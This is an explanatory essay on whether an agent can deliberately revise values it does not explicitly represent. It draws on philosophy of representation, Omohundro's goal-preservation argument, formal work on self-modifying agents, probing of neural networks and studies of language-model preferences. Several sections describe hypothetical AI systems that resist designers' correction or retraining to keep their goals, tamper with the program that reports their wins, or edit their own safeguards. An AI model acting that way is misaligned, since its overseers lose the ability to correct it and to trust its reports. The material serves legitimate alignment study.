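# Can an agent deliberately revise values it does not explicitly represent?

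## What an implicit value is, and what it takes to revise one deliberately

A value is a lasting disposition to favour some outcomes or actions over others. A value is explicit if the agent holds it in a form it can read, such as a program's utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for the program to maximize, or a chatbot's written instructions to be polite. The agent can reason from an explicit value, and anyone who wants to change it knows which line to edit. Implicit values shape choices without existing anywhere in such a form. They seem to include much of what people care about and much of what a neural network learns in training. An agent may have an implicit value without being able to state it, or without knowing that it is there.

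People sometimes try to change what they care about. A man might decide that he cares too much about status and try to care less. A revision is deliberate when the agent brings it about because it has judged that the value should change. An agent's values can also change through age, habit, the people around it or retraining by someone else, but those changes are not deliberate revisions by the agent. It is easy to picture an agent deliberately revising an explicit value. To revise an implicit one, the agent has to change something it cannot read, and it is not obvious that it can do this.

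### Explicit, implicit and tacit representation

The usual illustration is a chess program that the philosopher Daniel Dennett described in the late 1970s. A rival programmer had complained to him about it, saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet nothing in the program's many levels of explicit representation amounted to "I should get my queen out early".

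Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, describes several ways a program could come to bring its queen out early. It might follow a general rule, such as "bring out the highest-rated piece", and build the goal of moving the queen while it runs. Cummins sets this possibility aside as dull. The goal would be explicit, though absent from the code. In the more interesting cases, the program never produces the goal. It might consider its pieces from the least valuable upwards and move on whenever it finds no acceptable move. If its scoring rewards aggression, and aggressive moves are scarce in the opening, it will reach the queen far too soon. Or it might use poor tactics for controlling the centre, which good opponents exploit until only the queen can protect the knights. In that case, Cummins remarks, the goal is really the opponent's. Or the program might contain an instruction to deploy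 the queen early, which the machine carries out without representing it.

Removing the habit would require a different change in each case: rescoring the opening moves, improving the centre play, or deleting the instruction. Searching the code for a line about bringing the queen out early would succeed only where the instruction exists. The program with poor centre tactics would appear to have lost the habit whenever it played a weak opponent.

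The instruction case differs from the others because the rule is written down. Cummins still denies that the chess player knows or believes it. To do so, the player would have to be able to use the rule as a premise in reasoning and assess it against evidence. A machine that merely executes a rule no more knows it than a rubber band knows "if pulled, stretch". The program file may be stored on a disk, but the system that reads it is an interpreter, not the chess player. The same is true of neural networks. A network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the network responds, are listed explicitly in a file, but they are explicit to the software that runs the network, not to the network itself.

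Dennett later sorted these cases in *Styles of Mental Representation*, and Spitzer (2016) lays out and defends his scheme in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*. A system represents something explicitly when it holds a physical token of it, such as a sentence or a formula, and has some means of reading the token. It represents implicitly whatever follows logically from its explicit representations. A system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "all donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears, even if the matter has never come up. Dennett's example of tacit representation is a pocket calculator, which gives 4 for 2 + 2 without looking up a rule, because engineers built its circuits to behave in accordance with arithmetic. A calculator that looked up sums in a stored table would represent them explicitly, but an ordinary one never consults its circuits in this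 way. For Spitzer, a tacit representation is whatever in a system gives it a certain disposition.

In "implicit value" and "implicit attitude", the word "implicit" means roughly what Dennett calls tacit, not what he calls implicit. In Dennett's sense, a woman who explicitly values the happiness of all her nephews, and knows that Tom is one of them, implicitly values Tom's happiness, because she can make that value explicit with one step of inference. She can't do this with a tacit value. "Tacit" is also a loose category. In *On Being Inexplicit*, Chandler (2000) complains that Dennett groups rather different things under it, and quotes Dennett's admission that he had given the term "only an impressionistic, ostensive definition".

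Chandler also mentions a rival view from the cognitive scientist David Kirsh, who distrusted any definition of explicitness based on structure. For Kirsh, explicitness depends on how much work the system must do before it can use the information. The numeral "37" gives the number at once, while "the square root of 1,369" gives it only after some calculation, unless the reader has memorized the squares. So explicitness comes in degrees and depends on who is reading. Chandler is not persuaded, and holds that information is explicit once a system has extracted and used it. But for values, the idea of degrees seems right. Someone who has never said that she dislikes crowds may know it as soon as anyone asks, while someone else works it out only after ten years of leaving parties early.

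Philosophers disagree about whether a disposition counts as a value if nothing in the agent represents it. Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs and desires explain behaviour only where explicit internal states cause it. On that view, saying that the program wants to bring its queen out early is only a manner of speaking. Chandler answers that the program has a tacit desire to bring its queen out early, provided that this is what its behaviour is for. A habit meets that condition if somebody designed it or natural selection favoured it, but not if it is a by-product, like the one that good opponents provoke.

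Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, is more permissive, and applies Dennett's idea to neural networks. If a chess player had to consult an inner board and inner rules before every move, it would need a way to decide what to do on the inner board, and so on without end. At some point the system must simply act. AlphaZero, a chess-playing AI, may prefer one move to another because a very deep search of later positions came out better on average, in which case the reason lies in the search as a whole and not in any part of it. Many animals likewise pursue reproductive success through many separate behaviours without representing that goal anywhere. Smith, who works on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, does not deny that networks represent many things explicitly, but he disputes the assumption that they represent everything that way. Defining a value as a lasting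 disposition is consistent with his view, though it also includes some habits that nobody would call caring. This matters little for a study of revision, since an agent may want to get rid of such by-products as much as anything else.

### Values with no single location

A person who can state her values may still have others where she would not think to look. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, imagines Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household, sincerely kept the religious law and later became an atheist. Her opinions, feelings and choices are now secular. But when she plans lunch she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", she counts her days from sunset, and she divides her week into Shabbat and the rest. If she had asked "spicy or not?" instead, she might have eaten something else. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still values parts of her old life, and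 that these values lie in how she divides up her options.

The argument uses the framework of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a numerical reward what to do in each situation. Somebody first has to cut the world into situations and actions, and this cut is the agent's state space. The obvious view is that the reward holds the values and the state space merely reflects them. For some artificial agents Aronowitz accepts this. Take a robot whose designer rewards it for getting out of hedge mazes quickly. The designer can score each simplified picture *c* of the maze by the value of representation:

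VOR(*c*) = U(π_*c*) − C(*c*)

Here π_*c* is the best plan the robot can make with that picture, U is that plan's expected reward in the real maze, and C is the penalty for computing with the picture. A bare floor plan will probably score higher than a picture that includes every leaf. Given the mazes and the robot's limits, the reward determines which state space is best. An observer could guess something about the goal from the state space, because a robot built to trim the hedges would have to represent their height, but the guess would add no information beyond what the reward already determines.

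The way people divide up their state spaces comes from their language, upbringing and past, and they do not redraw it to suit their current goals. Aronowitz cites a study in which French and German speakers watched films and pressed a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely than the German speakers to mark a new event when a movement changed direction, which is where French also tends to use a new verb. Such divisions persist in memory because redrawing them whenever goals changed would be demanding and risky. Because the state space has its own history and still steers choices, Aronowitz counts it as part of valuing rather than a reflection of it.

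There is little evidence for the last step. Masha is a made-up example, and Aronowitz knows of no attempt to test whether people's past values survive in how they divide possibilities. One could also say that Masha has kept only a habit of attention. Either way, the example matters for revision because Masha deliberately gave up the dietary law but still asks the same question before lunch.

In *Ah Motiva 2*, Benson-Tilsen (2025) describes human values as even more widely distributed. He calls them "diasystemic", meaning that a value involves many parts of the mind instead of being a separate part. A friendship, for example, consists partly in noticing the friend in the street sooner than one would notice an acquaintance, and partly in skills and pastimes that go better with the friend there. These parts support each other, so when two friends have drifted apart, the old readiness to notice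 can bring the caring back.

Benson-Tilsen argues that something in the role of the hands is part of a person's liking for blueberries, because to like blueberries one must know what they are, and one learns this by handling them. This is a reply to the natural objection that the liking must sit in some deep circuit, which the eyes and hands merely serve. The reply seems to establish that a person needs hands, or a substitute, to acquire the value, but it is less clear whether they remain part of it afterwards. Benson-Tilsen also concedes that if someone wrote down that so-and-so is a good friend, and trusted the note, the note might carry the value on its own. But if Benson-Tilsen is right about how the parts of a friendship restore one another, an agent that changes one part of a value may find that the other parts change it back.

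### Implicit attitudes

In psychology, an implicit attitude is a person's evaluation of something as measured indirectly, for example by reaction times. It may differ from the evaluation the person states. A manager may sincerely say that women lead as well as men do, yet be slower to pair women's names than men's with words for leadership. Researchers disagree about whether an association, an unspoken belief or something else explains the delay. The gap between the measured and stated attitudes makes implicit attitudes a human test case for revising a value that one does not find by asking oneself.

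The best-known measure is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which the psychologist Anthony Greenwald and two colleagues introduced in 1998. Participants sort words or pictures as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. In one round, flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects share the other with unpleasant words. In another round, the pairing is reversed. Most people are faster when flowers are paired with pleasant words. The usual score is the difference in average response time between the rounds, divided by the spread of that person's response times. It measures the direction and strength of a preference between two categories, and participants don't have to state or endorse an opinion.

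### How training puts dispositions into weights

A neural network begins with more or less random weights. It receives an example and produces an answer, and a formula called the loss, L, measures how far the answer is from the wanted one. The training procedure then works out for each weight *w* whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

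*w* ← *w* − η · ∂L/∂*w*

The fraction ∂L/∂*w* is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. After many repetitions, the network gives answers much like those in the examples, though no one has written a rule into it. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) points out that the weights then determine how the network processes an input, and that a single weight does not generally correspond to a single rule, because the network spreads what it has learned over many weights.

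Good performance does not show which rule a network has learned. A network that tells cats from dogs by conforming to "pointy ears mean cat" may conform just as well to "slitted pupils mean cat". Budding recalls an image classifier that recognised horses by a watermark, which happened to appear on every horse picture in its training set. Following the philosopher Martin Davies, she therefore distinguishes conforming to a rule from tacitly knowing it, which requires a structure inside the network that corresponds to the rule and causes the behaviour. She argues that large language models can meet this condition, but calls the evidence that some do preliminary. The same doubt applies to values, since what looks like a network's concern for one thing may be concern for something else that accompanied it in the training examples.

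### Two buyers of washing machines

Suppose that agent A chooses washing machines with a stored formula,

score = −3 × noise − 1 × price,

where noise runs from 0 to 10 and price is in hundreds of dollars. A buys whichever machine scores highest. Agent B is a network. Its training examples were thousands of pairs of machines, each with a record of A's choice, and training has adjusted its weights until it picks as A picks. Offer them a quiet machine, with noise 2 and a price of $900, and a louder one, with noise 4 and a price of $200. A computes −15 for the quiet machine and −14 for the louder one, and buys the louder. B buys it too, though it need not contain a −3 anywhere.

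Now suppose each of them comes to care twice as much about noise. A replaces −3 with −6, the scores become −21 and −26, and A buys the quiet machine. Before buying anything, A can also work out that it will now pay up to $600 to reduce noise by one point, up from $300. The edit is trivial to make, although an agent that judges it by its current formula may see no reason to make it.

B, as described, can only choose. To revise anything, it needs some other abilities that people have, so suppose it can also reason in words, test itself on sample choices and arrange its own further training. It must still discover that noise affects its choices. It can take two machines that differ only in noise and raise the price of the quieter one until its choice flips, which happens at about $300 per point of noise. That gives the 3 to 1 ratio between its weights on noise and price. Such tests can reveal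 only the ratio, because a buyer with weights of −6 and −2 would make exactly the same purchases. The ratio is enough, since caring "twice as much" about noise only means something relative to price. But a careless test can mislead B. If the noisy machines in A's records were nearly always heavy, B may have learned to avoid heavy machines rather than noisy ones, and it will not notice if it tests itself on ordinary machines, in which noise and weight still go together.

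B then has to make the change without a number to edit. It could write itself a note, "count noise double", and consult it at every purchase. This adds an explicit value but leaves the implicit one unchanged, so B may act on the old value again if it forgets the note. It could also make up thousands of pairs, mark the choice that a buyer with a weight of −6 would make in each, and train on those. For this B needs a formula for the new value, but it doesn't need to know where the old one is stored in its weights. Or it could find a neighbour who cannot bear noise and train on the neighbour's purchases, which requires no formula for either value. Any of these methods might produce a B that pays $600 a point. B also has to test whether the training has changed what it will pay for a faster spin, because it cannot look that up.

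### The five steps

B needs five steps to do what A does in one: it must detect the value, describe it, judge it, change it and check the result. Each step might require an explicit representation of the old value, of the new one, or of neither.

An agent can start to detect an implicit value from very little. Masha might notice herself asking about meat and dairy, or a friend might point it out. It is not yet clear whether she has represented a value or only what she did at several lunches. An agent might even sense that something in its conduct is off without being able to say what.

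Describing the value means putting it into words or numbers, such as "$300 a point". If any step must produce an explicit representation of the old value, it seems to be this one. It is unclear how complete the description must be. If Benson-Tilsen is right, no sentence fully describes a friendship, and an IAT score describes an attitude only as a difference in speed. The source of the description may matter too, since B worked out its ratio by watching its own purchases, as a stranger could have done. An agent that knows what it wants to become may be able to skip this step.

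Cummins's conditions for belief apply when an agent judges a value, since it can hardly weigh a value that it cannot use as a premise. But the agent weighs its own description of the value, which may be wrong. If B has learned to avoid heavy machines but believes that it avoids noisy ones, it will judge a value it does not have. B might instead judge only the new value, or regret its past purchases one by one without stating either the old value or the new one in general terms. The standards it judges by may be no more explicit than the value it is judging.

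B needs a formula for the new value to make the change using the made-up pairs, but not using the neighbour's purchases. It is less clear that imitating the neighbour counts as deliberate revision. B has judged that it should be more like her, but it may be unable to say in what respect, and some would call that a decision to be influenced rather than a deliberate revision.

To check a revision, the agent needs a standard to compare the result with. A stated version of the new value would work, and perhaps the neighbour's next purchase would too. It is harder to confirm that the old value has gone, because the agent has to know where that value would show. Someone who tests the chess program only against beginners will miss the old value, because the queen stays at home in those games. Masha could review every opinion she holds without coming across the question she asks before lunch.

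## Why an agent with a written utility function would keep it

If agent A, the washing-machine buyer with the stored formula, uses that formula to decide whether to double its weight on noise, it will leave the weight unchanged. Doubling it would make the agent buy the quiet machine, which the current formula rates worse (−15) than the louder one (−14).

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) extends this thought to AI in general, predicting that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency. An agent chooses whatever it expects to serve its current goals best. A future self with different goals would usually do less for the current ones, so the agent rejects the change. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a robot whose utility function rewards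 winning chess games. The robot would resist being made to value checkers too, because it would then play less chess. The altered robot might be content playing both games, but the present robot makes the decision, and it values only chess.

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro describes three exceptions. A utility function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for as long as its stored function is zero. It might take up so much storage that deleting unused parts is worthwhile. Or the agent might gain from adding a taste for revenge and letting its opponents see it, since this could deter an attack. Omohundro later adds bargains made under pressure, such as a poor system taking money to promote a marketer's products, or a criminal one adopting law-abiding goals to stay out of prison. These revisions are deliberate but limited. The agent uses its current function to judge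 that having a different one would be better, and the argument includes no other standard by which it could judge the current one wrong.

The talk also considers systems whose designers may at first leave their goals "buried" in an algorithm. Omohundro expects such a system to make those goals explicit, because it will foresee that later versions of itself will also want to make changes, and it will want those changes to serve its present goals. Inconsistent preferences give an agent another reason to adopt a consistent utility function. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis can spend all its money travelling in circles, which a consistent utility function would prevent.

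If that is right, an agent with implicit values will soon try to write them down, but it may not be able to do so accurately. If agent B, the network that learned from A's purchases, mistook its dislike of heavy machines for a dislike of noise, it would write down and guard the wrong value.

### Three ways of valuing the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. In their model, an agent chooses both an action and its next utility function at every step. It can choose any function, which deliberately overstates what real agents can do. A utility function gives each history a number from 0 to 1, and a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. After installing a new function, the agent follows the policy,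 or rule for choosing actions, that is best for that function.

Let u₁ be the utility function the agent has when it decides, and u₂, u₃ and so on the functions it will have at later steps. Let h₁ be the history up to the end of the first step, h₂ the history up to the end of the second, and so on. The agents value a plan as follows:

hedonistic: E_same[u₂(h₁) + γ·u₃(h₂) + γ²·u₄(h₃) + …]

ignorant: E_same[u₁(h₁) + γ·u₁(h₂) + γ²·u₁(h₃) + …]

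realistic: E_actual[u₁(h₁) + γ·u₁(h₂) + γ²·u₁(h₃) + …]

E_same is the average the agent would expect if its present policy kept choosing all its actions. E_actual is the average if each action comes from whatever policy is in place at the time. The hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have then. The ignorant and realistic agents both score the future with their present function, but only the realistic one foresees that a new function would change its behaviour.

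Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface. By typing a certain command, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose that it plays one game a day, and that its original function, u₁, is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. It wins 80% of its games when it tries and 10% when it has no reason to try. With γ = 0.9, a steady utility of x per day is worth x/(1 − 0.9), or 10x. The bug works only today, so the agent must decide now whether to keep its function or switch, and it will try to win today's game either way.

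An agent that keeps its utility function can expect 0.8 a day, which all three agents value at 8. They disagree about switching. The hedonistic agent expects to score 1 every day, which comes to 10. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing as before, so it values switching at 8 too. The realistic agent expects 0.8 today and 0.1 a day from tomorrow, which comes to 0.8 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.7.

| Agent | Value of keeping | Value of switching | Choice |
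|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Switch |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Either |
| Realistic | 8 | 1.7 | Keep |

A small bonus would break the tie. If the command also gave the ignorant agent something worth 0.1 by its present utility function, the agent would switch and then lose nearly all its games, without having predicted the losses.

The theorems generalize the example. A hedonistic agent can do no better than to install the function that always returns 1, which gives the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ). For an ignorant agent, two policies that differ only in a self-modification have exactly the same value, so it may or may not modify itself. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally by u₁ in every situation it actually reaches. It may still rewrite itself, for instance to compute faster, but the change will not make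 it serve its original goal any worse. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved that an agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain would not change its utility function. Everitt and colleagues drop that condition and show that a realistic agent's changes are harmless however it breaks ties.

They admit that the good performance of realistic agents is nearly tautological, since they measure performance by u₁ and a realistic agent maximizes u₁. The more useful result is that a stable agent must foresee what a self-modification will do and judge the outcome by its current utility function. Stability can also be unwelcome, because a realistic agent with a badly chosen function will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. If the designers meant it to learn its goals gradually, it will want to stop learning and keep the goals it began with. The theorem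 also does not rule out the chess agent tampering with the program that reports its wins, since this leaves its utility function unchanged.

### Whether having a goal is a reason to keep it

Everitt and colleagues define a realistic agent as one that judges the future by its present goals. Omohundro's argument depends on the stronger claim that rational agents in general would do so. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject that claim in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, and that an agent does not break this rule by abandoning a goal.

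In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows that she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, then stops on the second because she no longer wants the wall to be blue. Supposedly, she never neglects a goal that she has at the time.

In a LessWrong forum discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a critic replied that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she still wants a blue wall and knowingly chooses the option that will leave it unfinished. This seems right about Marian, since she wants a blue wall and not merely to satisfy whatever wishes she has at the time, but it depends on her having that kind of goal. Another participant distinguished what a goal is about,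 such as destroying buildings, from whether the agent judges the future by the goals it has now or by those it will have then. Two agents could both care about chess but differ in which goals they use to judge the future.

People seem to want to preserve some of their values but not others. A woman may set up a trust so that her money goes to the causes she now supports, even if she later loses interest in them, yet not mind that her taste in music will change. The designer of an agent with a written utility function can determine whether it will try to keep its values by choosing the rule it uses to evaluate the future. If nobody has written such a rule, we can't tell whether an agent will try to keep its values just from knowing what they are.

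### Approving a successor without being stable

The same choice arises when an agent builds a successor instead of editing itself. In *Reflective stability*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if it would build only successors that think similarly in that respect. An agent that values only paperclips is stable in that value because it would try to build only other paperclip maximizers. He does not mean that stability is good, and few people would want a paperclip maximizer to keep its value.

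An agent can be reflectively consistent, meaning that it approves of successors like itself, without being reflectively stable. Yudkowsky's example is a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option whose expected utility is good enough. Suppose a chess-playing satisficer accepts anything worth at least 5. If a satisficing successor is worth 6 and a maximizer, which always takes the best option it can find, is worth 8, the agent approves of both. It is not reflectively stable because it may build the maximizer, which would have no reason to build a satisficer.

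Both successors want to win at chess, so the agent's utility function would survive either way. But the agent may lose its willingness to settle for good enough, which was part of how it chose and was not written in the function. Similarly, if the chess program that brings its queen out too early had a written goal of winning and could rewrite itself, it would drop the habit once it saw that the habit made it lose games. An agent that protects its written utility function therefore protects its implicit values only where they happen to serve the written ones.

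### Trusting a successor, and going on learning

An agent may want a successor with exactly its own goals and still be unable to approve one. Suppose the agent acts only when it can prove from its axioms that an action is safe, and the successor would follow the same rule with the same axioms. The agent can't check all of the successor's actions in advance, so it needs a general guarantee that any action the axioms prove safe is safe. But by Löb's theorem, a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The agent could therefore approve only those of its successor's actions that it had already proved safe itself, which leaves little reason to have a successor.

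LessWrong's *Tiling agents* calls this the Löbian obstacle. (An agent "tiles" if it builds similar or better versions of itself that do the same.) One suggestion in *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* is to bind every successor to the same restrictions, but then none could improve its basic logic. In this form, the obstacle affects agents that insist on proof. People hire and delegate without such proof, and Abram Demski, according to the research programme MATS, is studying when one probabilistic reasoner should trust another. The theorem about realistic agents avoids the problem by assuming that the agent knows what its modifications will do.

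Self-modification can also damage an agent's ability to learn while leaving its utility function intact. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) call this danger the utility-learning tension in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. An edit may raise the agent's utility on the evidence it has while weakening the conditions it needs to learn from further evidence. In their example, an agent learns to tell two kinds of points on a line apart by the sign of a polynomial, and it may raise the polynomial's degree by one whenever this improves its score. A polynomial of degree 1 changes sign at most once, but one of degree 10 can change sign ten times, which is enough to match any labelling of eleven points. If the agent has only eleven examples, a perfect fit at degree 10 is therefore no evidence that it will classify a twelfth correctly.

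The VC dimension of a family of rules is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For a self-modifying agent, the relevant family includes every rule that its way of modifying itself could lead it to use. Wang and colleagues prove that the agent is guaranteed to learn, whatever the source of its data, if and only if this family has a finite VC dimension. If the agent fits a polynomial and can keep raising its degree without limit, no fixed number of examples is enough to guarantee learning.

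Wang and colleagues also prove that some agents will destroy the guarantee, assuming a utility function with an explicit bonus for greater capacity and an endless supply of edits that add capacity without worsening the fit. Few designers would include such a bonus, though an agent could lose the guarantee without one. An agent that loses it may still learn well because, as they acknowledge, modern networks often learn far better than worst-case guarantees would suggest.

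The proposed safeguard accepts an edit only if it clearly improves results on separate test data and keeps the agent within a family of rules with a capacity limit set in advance. But the agent may be able to edit the safeguard too, and may have reason to, since the safeguard blocks some edits that would raise the agent's utility. Wang and colleagues do not claim to have solved this. In a follow-up, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), they argue that a safeguard is useless if it is just another learned preference in the part of the system the agent can edit.

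In the follow-up's small experiment on an artificial task, a learner that trained past a set limit was about as accurate as one that stopped there (91.5% against 91.7%), but it gained about 12% less from a later correction. Both gains were tiny (0.0044 and 0.0050), and the reported spread around each was over 0.003, so the experiment illustrates the idea but is weak evidence for it.

### What the argument assumes about the agent

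Omohundro's argument works for an agent that can consult its utility function. The function must be separate from the agent's policy, so that the agent can hold the function fixed while it imagines behaving differently. The agent must also be able to apply the function to proposed changes to the function itself. Agent A meets these conditions, since it can use its present formula to score the machine it would buy after an edit to that formula.

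B can consult its values after a fashion, by testing itself on sample choices, though it may misdescribe what it finds.

Separating the value from the policy is harder in B, which uses the same weights for valuing and choosing. Training that changes how B picks machines also changes whatever B was using as a standard, so no unchanged formula remains by which the new picks look worse. An observer can still describe B as having a utility function of some sort. Everitt and colleagues point out that, at least where agents cannot modify themselves, any policy is optimal for the function that assigns maximum utility whenever the latest action is the one the policy would choose. But B does not choose by that function. A realistic agent that did would object to every change in its own behaviour, however trivial.

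The assumption that the agent's values apply to proposals to change them fails most clearly. B learned from pairs of washing machines, not from proposals to retrain it. It could still evaluate such a proposal by predicting what it would buy after the training, comparing this with what it would pick now, and rejecting the training if the two differ. B would then be a realistic agent, at least about washing machines. But it would have to be disposed to make the comparison and act on the result, and a preference for quiet machines does not make it do either.

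Suppose two versions of B make identical purchases but have also learned to respond to proposals in words. One learned from conversations in which people were glad to get advice, the other from conversations in which people defended their tastes. The first may welcome retraining and the second refuse it, even though they value noise and price in exactly the same way. B's reaction to being modified is another learned disposition, and it need not follow from its other dispositions. Similarly, a man who cares a great deal about status may be delighted to hear of a way to care less.

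Omohundro's argument might apply to B later, if B wrote out its values or organized its many dispositions under a few general principles, a process some call value systematization. Until then, the argument does not predict that B will resist a change to its values. A has no reason to revise its value, even though it could do so with one keystroke. Revision would be much harder for B, though B may not object to it.

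### Copying the weights

It seems B could easily keep values it cannot read by copying its weights. A successor with the same weights will respond to the same inputs in the same way, apart from any randomness in how it runs. B could therefore protect "my values, whatever they are" without detecting or describing any of them. This is called de dicto preservation.

It lets B keep its values but gives B no reason to. Omohundro derives the reason from the utility function. His chess robot wants its successors to value chess because it wants to keep beating people and machines at the game. B would insist on an exact copy only if it had also learned to care what its successors are like.

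If A finds a faster way to search the catalogue, it can rewrite its search and keep its formula unchanged. B has no separate formula to keep, so training that makes it quicker or better informed may change weights that also affect what it prefers. B must either copy its weights exactly, which rules out improvement, or take some risk with its values.

Even if B is copied exactly, it may be unclear whether a value has survived. If B has been avoiding heavy machines, the copy will too, and it may buy a light but noisy model when one comes out. Someone who thought B valued quiet would then say the value was gone, although the copy's weights were the same as B's. If Benson-Tilsen is right that a value can be spread over skills, habits and surroundings, some of it may also be outside the copied file, so a copy without B's notes might shop quite differently.

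An old copy is more useful to an agent that wants to change. If B saves one before it retrains, it has a standard that the training can't alter. It can offer the same machines to both versions and see where they disagree. The old copy will favour its own choices, so it can't show that the new value is better, but it can help B find out whether the training changed only B's attitude to noise.

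## Locating a learned value inside a neural network

Agent B, the washing-machine network, can study its values only by watching what it picks. A researcher with access to B's internals can also look at its activations, the temporary numbers a network computes while it handles an input. If B registers how much it favours each machine, that information should be somewhere in its activations, even though nobody put it there and B has no words for it.

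### Probes and steering

The usual tool is a linear probe. The researcher shows the network many options, records its activations for each, and estimates from its choices how strongly it favours each one. She then looks for a weighted sum of the activations that predicts these strengths:

predicted score = *w* · *h* + *b*

Here *h* is the list of activations for one option, *w* is the probe's list of weights, and *b* is a constant. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The list *w* also defines a direction, and moving the activations in that direction raises the predicted score. She then tests the probe on options she left out of the fitting.

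Real networks have thousands of activations at each layer, but suppose B had two, and that the fitting gave *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = 0. A machine that produces the activations (3, 1) scores 5, and one that produces (2, 2) scores 2, so B should pick the first. To test whether the direction *w* influences B's choices, the researcher can use steering, which here means adding *w* to the second machine's activations while B is choosing. This changes (2, 2) to (4, 1) and raises the score from 2 to 7. If B now switches to the second machine, and adding random vectors of the same size doesn't make it switch, the direction can influence B's choices.

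Without such a test, a successful prediction is weak evidence that the probe has found the value. B's activations might encode the colour of each machine even if colour never affects a purchase. If most quiet machines are white, a probe could predict B's choices by detecting the colour.

Researchers can catch such mistakes in several ways. One is to train the probe on random labels. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that a probe can do well just by memorizing individual words, and that if it learns random labels equally well, its success on the real ones means little. Another is to change the input and see whether the same probe still works. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, reserves the term "strong decodability" for probes that pass this test without retraining,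 for example when the robot is told to pick up a different object. Researchers can also remove the direction and see whether behaviour changes.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured how much the features a probe uses to detect truth overlap with those the model uses to answer. They tested a probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B while the model, under an instruction to deceive, said whether statements were true or false. They split the model's activations into 16,384 features and ranked these twice, by how closely each matched the probe's direction and by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. The top 100 features on each list had only 12 in common. Removing features on both lists reversed between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe reversed 6%, and removing random ones reversed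 1%. Most of what the probe relied on therefore mattered little to the model's answers. *Representation Without Control* (2026) accordingly treats a probe combined with steering as a stricter test than either alone.

### What forced choices reveal

A probe for values needs a measure of what the network favours. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, obtained one for 23 language models. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked each model which of two it would prefer. The model had to answer "A" or "B". They repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options, and gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ² that best fitted the answers under this rule:

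P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ_*x* − μ_*y*) / √(σ_*x*² + σ_*y*²))

The function Φ, taken from the normal curve, turns the difference into a probability. If *x* has an average utility of 1.5 and *y* has 0.5, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

Such utilities fitted the choices of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples were circular, like the traveller's preferences among Memphis, New York and Chicago. Linear probes could also predict the utilities from the activations, and in large models these predictions matched the choices almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to those choices. But accurate prediction doesn't show whether the models use the information the probes detect.

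Some of the preferences are ones no developer would have written down. From GPT-4o's choices between different numbers of lives, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They note that the model may deny any such preference when asked directly. This looks like an implicit value, and they inferred it from choices, much as B found that it pays $300 per point of noise. They also had models rate futures in which the models' own preferences were reversed. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their stronger preferences, as Omohundro would have predicted, though these ratings of imagined futures don't show that the models would resist a real change.

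Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, object that the ranking of countries depends on how the question is asked. When they gave GPT-4o a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" in every comparison between the eleven countries. When they removed the midpoint, a ranking returned. When five models answered survey questions, reversing the answer options or asking for a number instead of words often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) likewise found large inconsistencies in models' preference judgments, though it notes that people are inconsistent too.

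Mazeika and colleagues had checked for some of this. GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors or relabelled the options. These checks all kept the forced choice, however, so they don't answer Khan and colleagues. Swapping the order of the options may partly answer them. A model with no preference might always say "A", but averaged over both orders this comes out as indifference, not a ranking. So something in GPT-4o seems to favour some countries when it has to choose. It may have learned to say that all lives are equal and also have a weak leaning that this answer usually hides, like the manager who sincerely says that women lead as well as men do. Or the leaning may have no effect outside such questions.

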